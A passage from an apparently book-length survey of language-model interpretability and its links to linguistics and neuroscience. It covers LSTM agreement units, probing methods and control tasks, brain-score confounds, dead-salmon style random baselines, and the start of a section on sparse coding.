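| I know what she liked | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| I know that she liked | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| Difference | 6 bits | −5 bits |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 11 bits. A large positive number means that "what" makes an object less expected and a gap more expected. A model that merely gave "it" a low probability everywhere would score zero.

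In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, a test set that covers 67 grammatical phenomena in English with 1,000 minimal pairs each. A program generated the sentences and English speakers checked them. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test can show which parts of grammar a model handles poorly, but a high score, like other behavioral evidence, doesn't establish that the model tracks sentence structure.

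### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the answer inside Gulordava's English network. Yair Lakretz and his coauthor Stanislas Dehaene worked at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging center near Paris. Much as a neurologist studies the effects of damage to part of the brain, the team set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and retested it on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy".

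Two units stood out:

| Subject and attractor | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | small or no loss |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | small or no loss | 54.2% |

Without unit 776, the network did no better than chance when the subject was plural, and without unit 988 it did little better than chance when the subject was singular. No other unit had a comparable effect. Neither unit was needed for simple sentences like "the boy greets the guy".

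This is a double dissociation, and Chater's warning applies that such a pattern needs support from other evidence. Lakretz and colleagues provided some by examining how the two units work. Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell, which the network updates at every word:

new content = (forget gate × old content) + (input gate × candidate)

The candidate is a value computed from the current word and the network's previous state, and both gates lie between 0 and 1. A forget gate at 1 keeps the old content, despite its name, and a gate at 0 erases it. An input gate at 1 lets the candidate in. An idealized plural unit, with invented values, would read "The boys near the car" as follows:

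| Word | Old content | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| car | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

The unit stores a value at "boys" and then blocks new input. If the gates at "car" had the values they had at "boys", the stored value would change to 0.8 and the network would lose the plural. A third gate releases the stored value when the verb is due, and the unit's outgoing weights then have opposite effects on the scores of singular and plural verbs.

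The real units behaved much like this. The main difference was that their input gates stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

To find what sets the gates at the right moments, the researchers trained a linear model to predict from the network's activations how many phrases were still incomplete at each word, a rough measure of sentence structure. The linear model explained 85% of the variation in this count in new sentences and relied heavily on a small group of units. On most kinds of sentence with an attractor, removing these units reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size.

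One member of the group, unit 1150, had an especially clear pattern. Its activity rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped right after, even when another verb came in between. Its weights to the number units' forget gates were among the most strongly positive in the network, and its weights to their input gates were among the most strongly negative. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore makes the number units keep their stored information and prevents new nouns from changing it.

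The evidence is weaker for unit 1150 than for units 776 and 988. Its activity and connections fit the explanation very well, but removing it alone must have done less damage than removing either number unit, or it would have stood out in the first experiment. Other units may perform some of the same function. Still, a network that only followed a rule like "agree with the first noun" would not need a unit that tracks where a clause begins and ends, so the network's success was not due entirely to shallow heuristics.

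Ten other units stored only whether the most recent noun was singular or plural, which is why the network could handle simple sentences without units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues found that these two long-range units nearly always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb. The ten short-range units may have interfered. From behavior alone, these errors would have looked like ignorance of grammar.

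### A prediction about people

If only one or two units can carry grammatical number over a distance, the network should fail when it has to track two subjects at once, as in "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters". The number units hold the plural of "boys" until "know", so no reliable unit is left to carry the singular of "farmer" past "fathers" to "watches". The network should therefore get "know" right and "watches" wrong, even though "know" is farther from its subject.

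Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this in Italian. They first checked that the mechanism was not peculiar to one network, as Hinton and Shallice's apparent store of food words had been. In each of 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance when the subject was plural and the attractor singular. A few units also carried grammatical gender.

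The prediction held for the network. When the two subjects differed in number, the network handled the outer verb well but got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually making it agree with the outer subject. It did better than chance on the inner verb when the inner subject stood right before it, where the short-range units could help.

The researchers then tested whether people have a similar limitation. They showed sentences one word at a time to 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who were asked to report any errors they noticed. As predicted, when one subject was singular and the other plural, the mismatch hurt performance more on inner verbs than on outer ones. The researchers also predicted that this effect would be larger when other words separated the inner subject from its verb, but it was not. On those sentences, people stayed only marginally above chance (p =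 0.028) where the network fell below it.

The comparison with chance is rough, because the network chose between two verb forms while people had to notice a wrong one. People who tend to answer "correct" when unsure would miss more errors, however well they know the grammar. Still, the difference suggests that people do not use quite the same mechanism as the network. Lakretz and colleagues propose that the difference may be one of degree, with the network able to handle one long dependency at a time and people able to handle two but not three.

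### From single units to directions in transformers

Transformers, which later replaced LSTMs, lack these memory gates. Lakretz and colleagues had speculated that gates make a network more likely to store simple features in single units, because each gate acts on one unit. If so, grammar in a transformer should be spread across more units.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this. They studied seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights and, for each phenomenon in BLiMP, found the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Switching off these units lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss was 20.9 points in a model from Google and 0.8 in one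 from DeepSeek. By contrast, removing one of the LSTM's 1,300 units could reduce its accuracy to chance. The newer study found nothing like unit 776, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison because BLiMP covers many phenomena besides agreement over a distance.

They did find that different kinds of agreement share units. Agreement between subject and verb, between a noun and a word like "these", and between a pronoun like "themselves" and its antecedent shared 15% to 23% of their top units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. The models' internal organization thus partly matches a grouping that linguists had made on theoretical grounds. Several of BLiMP's other categories, such as quantifiers, had little counterpart inside the models.

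If information is spread over many units, a researcher can intervene on a direction instead. Suppose that the sum of two units tracks progress through a sentence and their difference tracks number, as in the invented network that read "boy who dogs chase walks". After "boy", the units are at (3, 1). In the plural sentence they are at (4, 6) after "chase". Copying both units from the plural sentence would change the position as well as the number. But a researcher can keep the sum from the first sentence, 4, and take only the difference from the second, −2. The result is (1, 3), exactly the state after "boys". In general, if **b** and **s** are the lists of activations from the two runs and **a** is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

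**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

where **s**·**a** measures how far **s** extends along the direction. Everything at right angles to **a** stays as it was.

In a real network, the right direction is not known in advance. A method called distributed alignment search finds one by starting from a random direction, making the swap on many minimal pairs, and adjusting the direction until the model's next word fits the other sentence. The model's weights do not change.

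In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared this method with six others on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia, a family of openly available transformers, and found that it had by far the largest effect. In the largest model tested, which has 6.9 billion weights, it changed the log odds of the two words by 9.95 on average, nearly three times as much as a direction from an ordinary probe did.

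However, much of this success may come from the method's own training. To check, the researchers replaced the correct next words with two arbitrary words unrelated to the grammar, "dog" and "give". The method could often make the model produce those too. After they subtracted this effect, the method scored only 2.48, while the probe scored 3.79. The method even found effects in an untrained model with random weights. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model uses a direction, and later studies needed comparisons that would expose a false success.

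CausalGym also traced how a mechanism develops during training. English allows "any" in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", but not if "The" replaces "No". Early in the training of a Pythia model with a billion weights, the information from "No" went directly to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses the next word. Later the model passed it along in stages, through "that", "has" and the main verb. These intermediate steps appeared rather suddenly.

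### Filler–gap constructions and islands

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used the method to test an old idea in linguistics. "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" look different, but in many theories they share the same underlying link between a filler and a gap. If a model also represents them with a shared link, a direction trained on one construction should work in the other.

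They tried this with seven constructions. Directions trained on some of them made the model predict a gap in others. In single-clause sentences, this effect was significantly stronger at every position than the effect on two control tasks. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other had the same possible next words as the filler–gap sentences but no filler, to catch directions that only raised the probability of a period. These results address much of the worry CausalGym raised, since a direction that had only been fit to arbitrary answers would not be expected to work in a new construction.

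The sharing was incomplete. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), a distinction that the usual accounts of these constructions do not treat as important. Mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones, with some exceptions. Directions from single-clause sentences transferred only weakly to sentences with two clauses. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the results could be read as a noisy version of human grammar, or as a sign that the rules are fuzzy in people too. Their data don't show which reading is right, and they tested only English sentences built from templates.

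A harder test concerns islands, constructions that block a filler–gap link. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong because the gap is in only one of two verb phrases joined by "and". But "I know what she looked down and saw" has the same form and sounds fine to most people. Children seem to hear little that would tell them which of these sentences are unacceptable, so many linguists have inferred that some knowledge of grammar must be innate.

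Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, used the four-surprisal calculation described above to compare 25 models with ratings that an earlier study had collected from 442 people. The correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the models had learned roughly how bad each sentence sounds rather than just a blanket ban.

Next they looked inside three of the models. Directions trained on ordinary questions without "and" also worked on the joined verb phrases, but they worked less well on less acceptable sentences. This suggests that the model uses its usual filler–gap mechanism and blocks it to varying degrees. They then trained other directions to turn an unacceptable sentence into an acceptable one, and ran a large body of unrelated text through the models to find the sentences at either end of those directions. At one end, "and"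 joined things that were related in some way, while at the other it only listed them. Boguraev and Mahowald propose this difference as a hypothesis about English that linguists could test in people.

The internal evidence so far supports neither a full set of abstract rules nor mere memorization of word sequences. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models seem to reuse mechanisms across some grammatical tasks, but that those mechanisms are spread out, depend on how common a construction is, and are only partly understood. Almost all the causal work has used openly available models with fewer than ten billion weights.

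### Do models tell us anything about human language?

These findings are about networks. Whether they also bear on human language is a separate dispute, and an unusually heated one.

Chomsky, the linguist Andrea Moro and others have argued that language models do not help explain human language. One reason they give is that the models differ too much from people in design and in the amount of text they learn from. Another is that a neural network can learn to approximate almost any pattern, so its success with language tells us nothing about how human language works. Futrell and Mahowald compare this second argument to a criticism of epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' motions. With enough epicycles one can reproduce any path, so a good fit doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

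The argument that models can learn anything equally well implies that they should have no more trouble with a language that no human community could speak than with English. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in unnatural ways, such as by scrambling the word order, and trained small models on the results. The models learned ordinary English more readily. This counts against the strong claim that models learn every kind of language equally well, though it doesn't show that models and people generally learn the same languages more easily.

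At the other extreme, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. On this view, grammatical theory contributed little to the only machines that use language well, so the science of language should start again from those machines. Futrell and Mahowald reject this as well. They think models can be working examples of how a system might learn and represent language, but that researchers still need linguists' discoveries about structure to describe what the models have learned. The studies of agreement and islands support them, since researchers would not have known to test "The keys to the cabinet" without such discoveries.

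Another objection is that people know the rules of their language even when they make mistakes, whereas a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald answer that researchers never observe this knowledge in people either, but infer it from what people say and which sentences they accept, and could make the same inference about a network. The LSTM's number units seem to be a good example of such knowledge, because they usually held the right answer even when the network gave the wrong one.

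A model that learns islands from text is a counterexample to the claim that no general-purpose learner could do so. It is weaker evidence about children if it needed far more text than they hear. Children hear fewer than 30 million words in their first three years. Lakretz's Italian networks learned from about 80 million, which is not a very large difference, but current models train on vastly more. Some constructions do seem to require a lot of text. In 2024, Nur Lan and colleagues found that models trained on small collections struggled with certain rarer kinds of gap unless the researchers added examples.

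Studying a model can only suggest hypotheses about how people process sentences. Lakretz and colleagues tested two such hypotheses on Italian speakers, and the results supported one of them.

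## Brain-imaging analyses applied to networks, and their false positives, 2017–2026

Neuroscientists developed statistical methods for finding patterns in brain scans before large language models existed. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Scanning a person reading a sentence yields thousands of numbers, and so does recording the activity of a language model layer processing the same sentence. Researchers can therefore apply much the same statistics to both and make much the same mistakes.

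### Decoding a brain and probing a network

Early imaging studies mostly looked for brain areas that responded more strongly to one kind of stimulus than to another. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats and other objects, and worked out which category a person was seeing from the pattern of activity across part of the visual cortex. This approach became known as multi-voxel pattern analysis. Typically, a researcher labels each scan with what the person was seeing, trains a classifier on most of the scans and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does better than chance, the pattern carries information about the category, even if no single voxel does so reliably.

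Training a probe on a network is the same procedure as decoding brain activity, with units in place of voxels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) includes decoding in a guide to neuroscience methods for people who study AI. Networks are easier to decode than brains, because a researcher can read every unit exactly, whereas a voxel blends the activity of a huge number of neurons and the scanner adds noise. But the conclusion is no stronger for networks, because a probe can read grammatical number from a unit that plays no part in the network's answer, just as a decoder may pick up information that the brain never uses.

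### A sentence tree in the activations

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the structure of the whole sentence, whereas many probes test for one label per word, such as "noun". Linguists often draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence.

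Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that distances between activations match distances in the tree, once one ignores everything in the activations that has nothing to do with grammar. If **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the lists of activations for two words, the probe computes

d² = (**B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)) · (**B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ))

In words, it subtracts one list from the other, multiplies the result by a matrix **B**, squares each of the resulting numbers and adds them up. The matrix selects and combines the parts of the activations that matter. Suppose that a network has three units, with these invented activations:

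| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| was | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| store | 0 | 1.73 | 3 |

Unit 3 separates nouns from verbs. If **B** keeps units 1 and 2 and drops unit 3, the squared distances become:

| Pair | Links in the tree | All three units | After applying **B** |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| was, store | 4 | 13 | 4 |

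With all three units, "chef" is closer to "store" than to "was". After applying **B**, the distances match the tree exactly.

In a real network, nobody knows **B** in advance. Hewitt and Manning took sentences that already had trees, and adjusted **B** to make the squared distances as close as possible to the numbers of links, averaged over all pairs of words. The language model's own weights did not change. On new sentences, they joined the words into the tree with the shortest total distance and counted how many links were right:

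| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word simply linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| ELMo's embeddings passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo is an LSTM-based model and BERT is a transformer from Google, both from 2018. The most informative comparison is between ELMo's trained layer and the untrained one, because the probe could use word order and word identity in both. Training raised the probe's score by about 17 percentage points. Each list held 1,024 numbers, but keeping more than 64 to 128 dimensions in **B** did not improve the probe's score.

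This tree could explain how a model gets agreement right, because a verb is one link from its subject and further from any attractor. Hewitt's blog post about the probe, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows that the subject and verb stayed close in BERT as he added more attractors, even where other links in the tree were wrong. However, he and Manning did not change the activations, so they could not tell whether BERT uses these distances. Hewitt notes that a probe can only show whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract.

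It is also unclear how much of the probe's success is due to grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested it on grammatical nonsense, much as Gulordava and colleagues had tested LSTMs. The probe did worse than on ordinary sentences, which suggests that it had partly relied on word meanings. How it compares with a conventional parser depends on the score used. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), an equally simple parser got 11.1 percentage points more links right in English, but the structural probe reproduced the distances better. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the probe to newer models, and *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends it to the direction and type of each link, which distances alone don't capture.

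### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any task from activations that only identify each word. If it memorizes that "cat" is a noun and "the" is an article, it will label most words correctly even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a category. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing.

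Their main example was labeling words with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used that label wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always count as an adverb and "the" as a plural noun. Since these labels have nothing to do with English, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, two probes gave these results:

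| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of the same type scored 92.3% with real answers and 93.0% with random ones.

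Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task differs in kind from a real linguistic task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. No real linguistic task rewards memorization to the same degree. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is larger when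 the probe has to be complicated or needs many examples, so memorizing the labels increases it.

The objection seems right, but it mostly shows that a control has to be designed for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this well. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

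### Representational similarity analysis

To compare a network with a brain, a researcher has to get around the fact that no unit corresponds to any particular voxel. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by which stimuli each one treats as alike. Here is an example with three sentences, two units and three voxels, all with invented values:

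| Sentence | Units | Voxels |
|---|---|---|
| A. The dog chased the cat | 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| B. The cat chased the dog | 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| C. The bank that my sister works for raised its interest rates again | 5, 4 | 6, 4, 3 |

The researcher first calculates how far apart each pair of sentences is within the network, then does the same within the brain:

| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain | Difference in length |
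|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 words |
| A and C | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7 words |
| B and C | 4.2 | 4.9 | 7 words |

The last step is to correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank. Both systems put A and B closest together and A and C furthest apart, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible. Three pairs are weak evidence, since two unrelated systems would agree on the order one time in six. Real studies use many more stimuli, and a hundred sentences give 4,950 pairs.

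The method needs no training, so it has no probe that could learn the task by itself. It can also compare any two systems, including networks of different sizes. In 2014, Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used it to compare computer-vision models with a visual area of the brain, and Samira Abnar and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019.

But a high correlation doesn't show what the two systems have in common. In the example, the network and the brain might both register who chased whom, the difference between animals and finance, or just the length of the sentence. A "model" based only on the number of words has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the brain. Adding more sentences would not fix this if the sentences on different topics also differed in length.

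### Predicting brain activity from a language model

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus, whereas a decoder does the reverse. A researcher gives a language model the same sentences a person read and records the activations of one layer. For each voxel, the researcher finds the weighted sum of activations that best matches the voxel's responses, then tests the prediction on sentences set aside earlier. The accuracy, averaged over voxels, is the language model's brain score.

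In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language*. They calculated brain scores for 43 models on three datasets. In the first, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, with one scan after each sentence. Nine people read 96 passages in one experiment, and six read 72 in another. The second came from electrodes on the brains of five people who read 52 eight-word sentences. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

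GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, had the highest score. On the passages, it accounted for 100% of the variation that remained after allowing for noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, while skill at other language tasks was not linked to higher scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system may itself be optimized for prediction. Untrained models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design is itself somewhat brain-like.

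### Sentence length, position and other confounds

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the same three datasets. The psychologist Idan Blank worked on both this paper and the 2021 study.

Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbors from its own passage in the training set. Brain signals change slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used no linguistic information, only which passage each scan belonged to and which scans were close in time. It predicted the brain data better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for 81.5% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in the first passage experiment and 62.7% in the second. When they kept each passage within a single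 set, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed.

Using this stricter division, they looked for the simplest features that could replace the language model. For the untrained GPT2-XL, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of the explained variation in the first experiment and 100% in the second. An untrained transformer contains both features because it marks each token's position, and its activations add up to a larger total for a longer sentence. The success of untrained models is therefore not evidence that transformers are brain-like.

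For the trained model, the researchers added features one at a time:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variation, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word meanings, regardless of context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the total variation, much of which is noise. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of what the trained model explained. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

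These results undermine the claim that high brain scores show a shared method of processing language, but brains and models still have something in common. Word meanings accounted for a large part of the fit, and words with related meanings produce related patterns in both, which is a real if unsurprising similarity. Feghhi and colleagues say that the difference between simple features and language models may be much larger in datasets with many hours of scans per person, which they did not test. Much of the same group continued the criticism in a *Nature Communications* paper (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) whose title attributes "spurious alignment" to "non-robust methods and overlooked confounds".

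The best counterevidence comes from predictions about new sentences. In 2024, before the critique appeared, Greta Tuckute and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 study, used an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to choose sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. The sentences had those effects in people whose data had not been used to choose them. Every sentence had six words, so length cannot explain the result.

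Other studies support a real but limited similarity between language models and the brain. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, compared several types of model on scans of 51 people, with tighter controls on model size and training text. Training improved the fit, as one would expect if learned knowledge of language contributes to it. But models that predicted words better did not reliably fit the brain better, which weakens the argument that the brain is optimized for prediction. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* finds that models are worst at predicting brain responses to passages that involve social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Training GPT2-XL further on those topics improved its predictions.

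*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an intervention rather than a correlation. The researchers trained some models to be worse at predicting people's brain responses, and trained comparison models to keep that ability. The first group also did worse on tests of grammar and other aspects of language. This suggests that whatever helps a model predict brain responses also supports its language ability. But the result does not rule out the simple confounds, because a model that lost track of word position would probably do worse at both.

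### A microprocessor whose workings were known

The dispute over brain scores is hard to settle because nobody knows how the brain processes a sentence. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and in an early Atari game console, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviors.

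In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for just one game, but only because they perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which that game happened to need at a point where the others did not. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might take it as evidence of an area dedicated to Donkey Kong, one of the games tested.

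Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method for finding activity patterns shared across many transistors did better, and picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered the organization an engineer would describe, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and control circuits that carry out instructions.

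A processor differs from a brain in many ways, and three games are a very small set of behaviors. If Jonas and Kording had tested many small programs, they would have found that the supposed Donkey Kong transistors mattered for other programs too. This supports their point that even true lesion results, like theirs, don't justify naming a part after the one task that revealed it. Li and Subramani ran into the same problem in language models, where circuits found using one task also mattered for others.

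Complete data did not prevent these mistakes. Jonas and Kording had every connection and could record every transistor. He et al. mention a parallel in the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone was not enough to explain its behavior.

### The dead salmon

Another way to test a method is to apply it to something that cannot have the property it is meant to detect. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified voxels in the salmon as responding to the task.

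The cause was a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. If a researcher counts a voxel as active when its signal would arise by chance only 5% of the time, about 50 out of 1,000 voxels of pure noise will pass. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005%. The salmon study became part of a wider reassessment of brain imaging, in which researchers also found that different teams could reach different conclusions from the same data.

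*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inside of AI models has a more serious version of the same problem. Here the dead salmon is a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether a review was positive or negative. They found many correlations that looked significant, and a probe predicted the answer better than chance.

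A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but the probe's success isn't just chance, because random layers scramble the information in their input without erasing it. A sentence with "awful" still produces different activations from one with "wonderful", and the probe learns to distinguish them. Plate warned about a version of the same problem in Elman's clusters. The paper cites similar false findings from other methods, including sparse autoencoders and techniques that intervene on activations.

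### Testing against random networks

Its remedy is to state an alternative explanation, build it and test against it. The simplest alternative is a copy of the network with random weights. The researcher applies the same method to many such copies and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. With k such copies out of B, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time.

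In the film-review task, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none scored significantly higher than probes on random networks. In the second task, labeling parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and the test measures what the trained layers add.

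The third task came from a 2024 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. The dead-salmon researchers repeated part of it with a small Pythia model, but kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe still explained 38% after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. So the model does develop its own representation of where places are, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

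Researchers should use such tests routinely, since running the same probe again on random copies of the network takes little effort. But the tests catch only some errors. The paper calls the removal of dead-salmon findings "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all pass the comparison with a random network.

The network in the earlier example answers "are" whenever either of two units, A and B, signals a plural. If both units signal every plural, the network still answers correctly when a researcher switches off everything except A, or everything except B. "A does it" and "B does it" therefore both pass the usual test, and choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help because they are equally simple. Patching can rule out both. Copying A's value from a plural run into a singular one flips the answer, which "B does it" fails to predict, and copying B's value rules out "A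 does it" in the same way.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to search exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, even when they kept only the simplest ones that fit. The dead-salmon paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations instead of picking one, but for a large model the set may be too big to list.

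A comparison with random networks would not have helped Jonas and Kording either. A chip with random wiring can't run games, so their lesion results would have passed the test easily and still have been misleading. It would have helped to test a rival explanation that makes different predictions, such as that the transistors do arithmetic, using programs that need arithmetic in different places.

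In the dispute over brain scores, researchers tested an untrained network. Its high score indicated that something other than learned language was driving the predictions, though some of the researchers at first took it as a discovery about transformers. The score didn't identify the cause, so Feghhi and colleagues had to guess that it was sentence length and position, and then test that guess.

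## Sparse coding and physical theories of learning enter interpretability, 2021–2026

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. In the early 2020s, researchers began to borrow theories that might make them less dependent on such labels. Sparse coding, from visual neuroscience, gave them a way to look for features without labels. With computational mechanics, from physics, they could use the statistics of a model's training data to derive what the model should represent. Singular learning theory, from mathematical statistics, concerns how a network's solution changes as it learns. A borrowed theory may provide a prediction that an experiment could contradict, a tool that works whether or not the theory is right, or only a new vocabulary.

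### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

Many cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, proposed that this is because the brain describes each image with a few active cells out of a large population. They wrote a program that learned a set of patterns and added them together to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. Most of the learned patterns looked like short edges, much like those that real cells respond to.

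In the form now common, the program minimizes

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + c(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here **x** is the image patch, each z is the strength of one pattern, and **x̂** is the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its strength. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a substitute for the number of active patterns, which is harder to minimize directly. The constant c sets how much error to allow in order to use fewer patterns.

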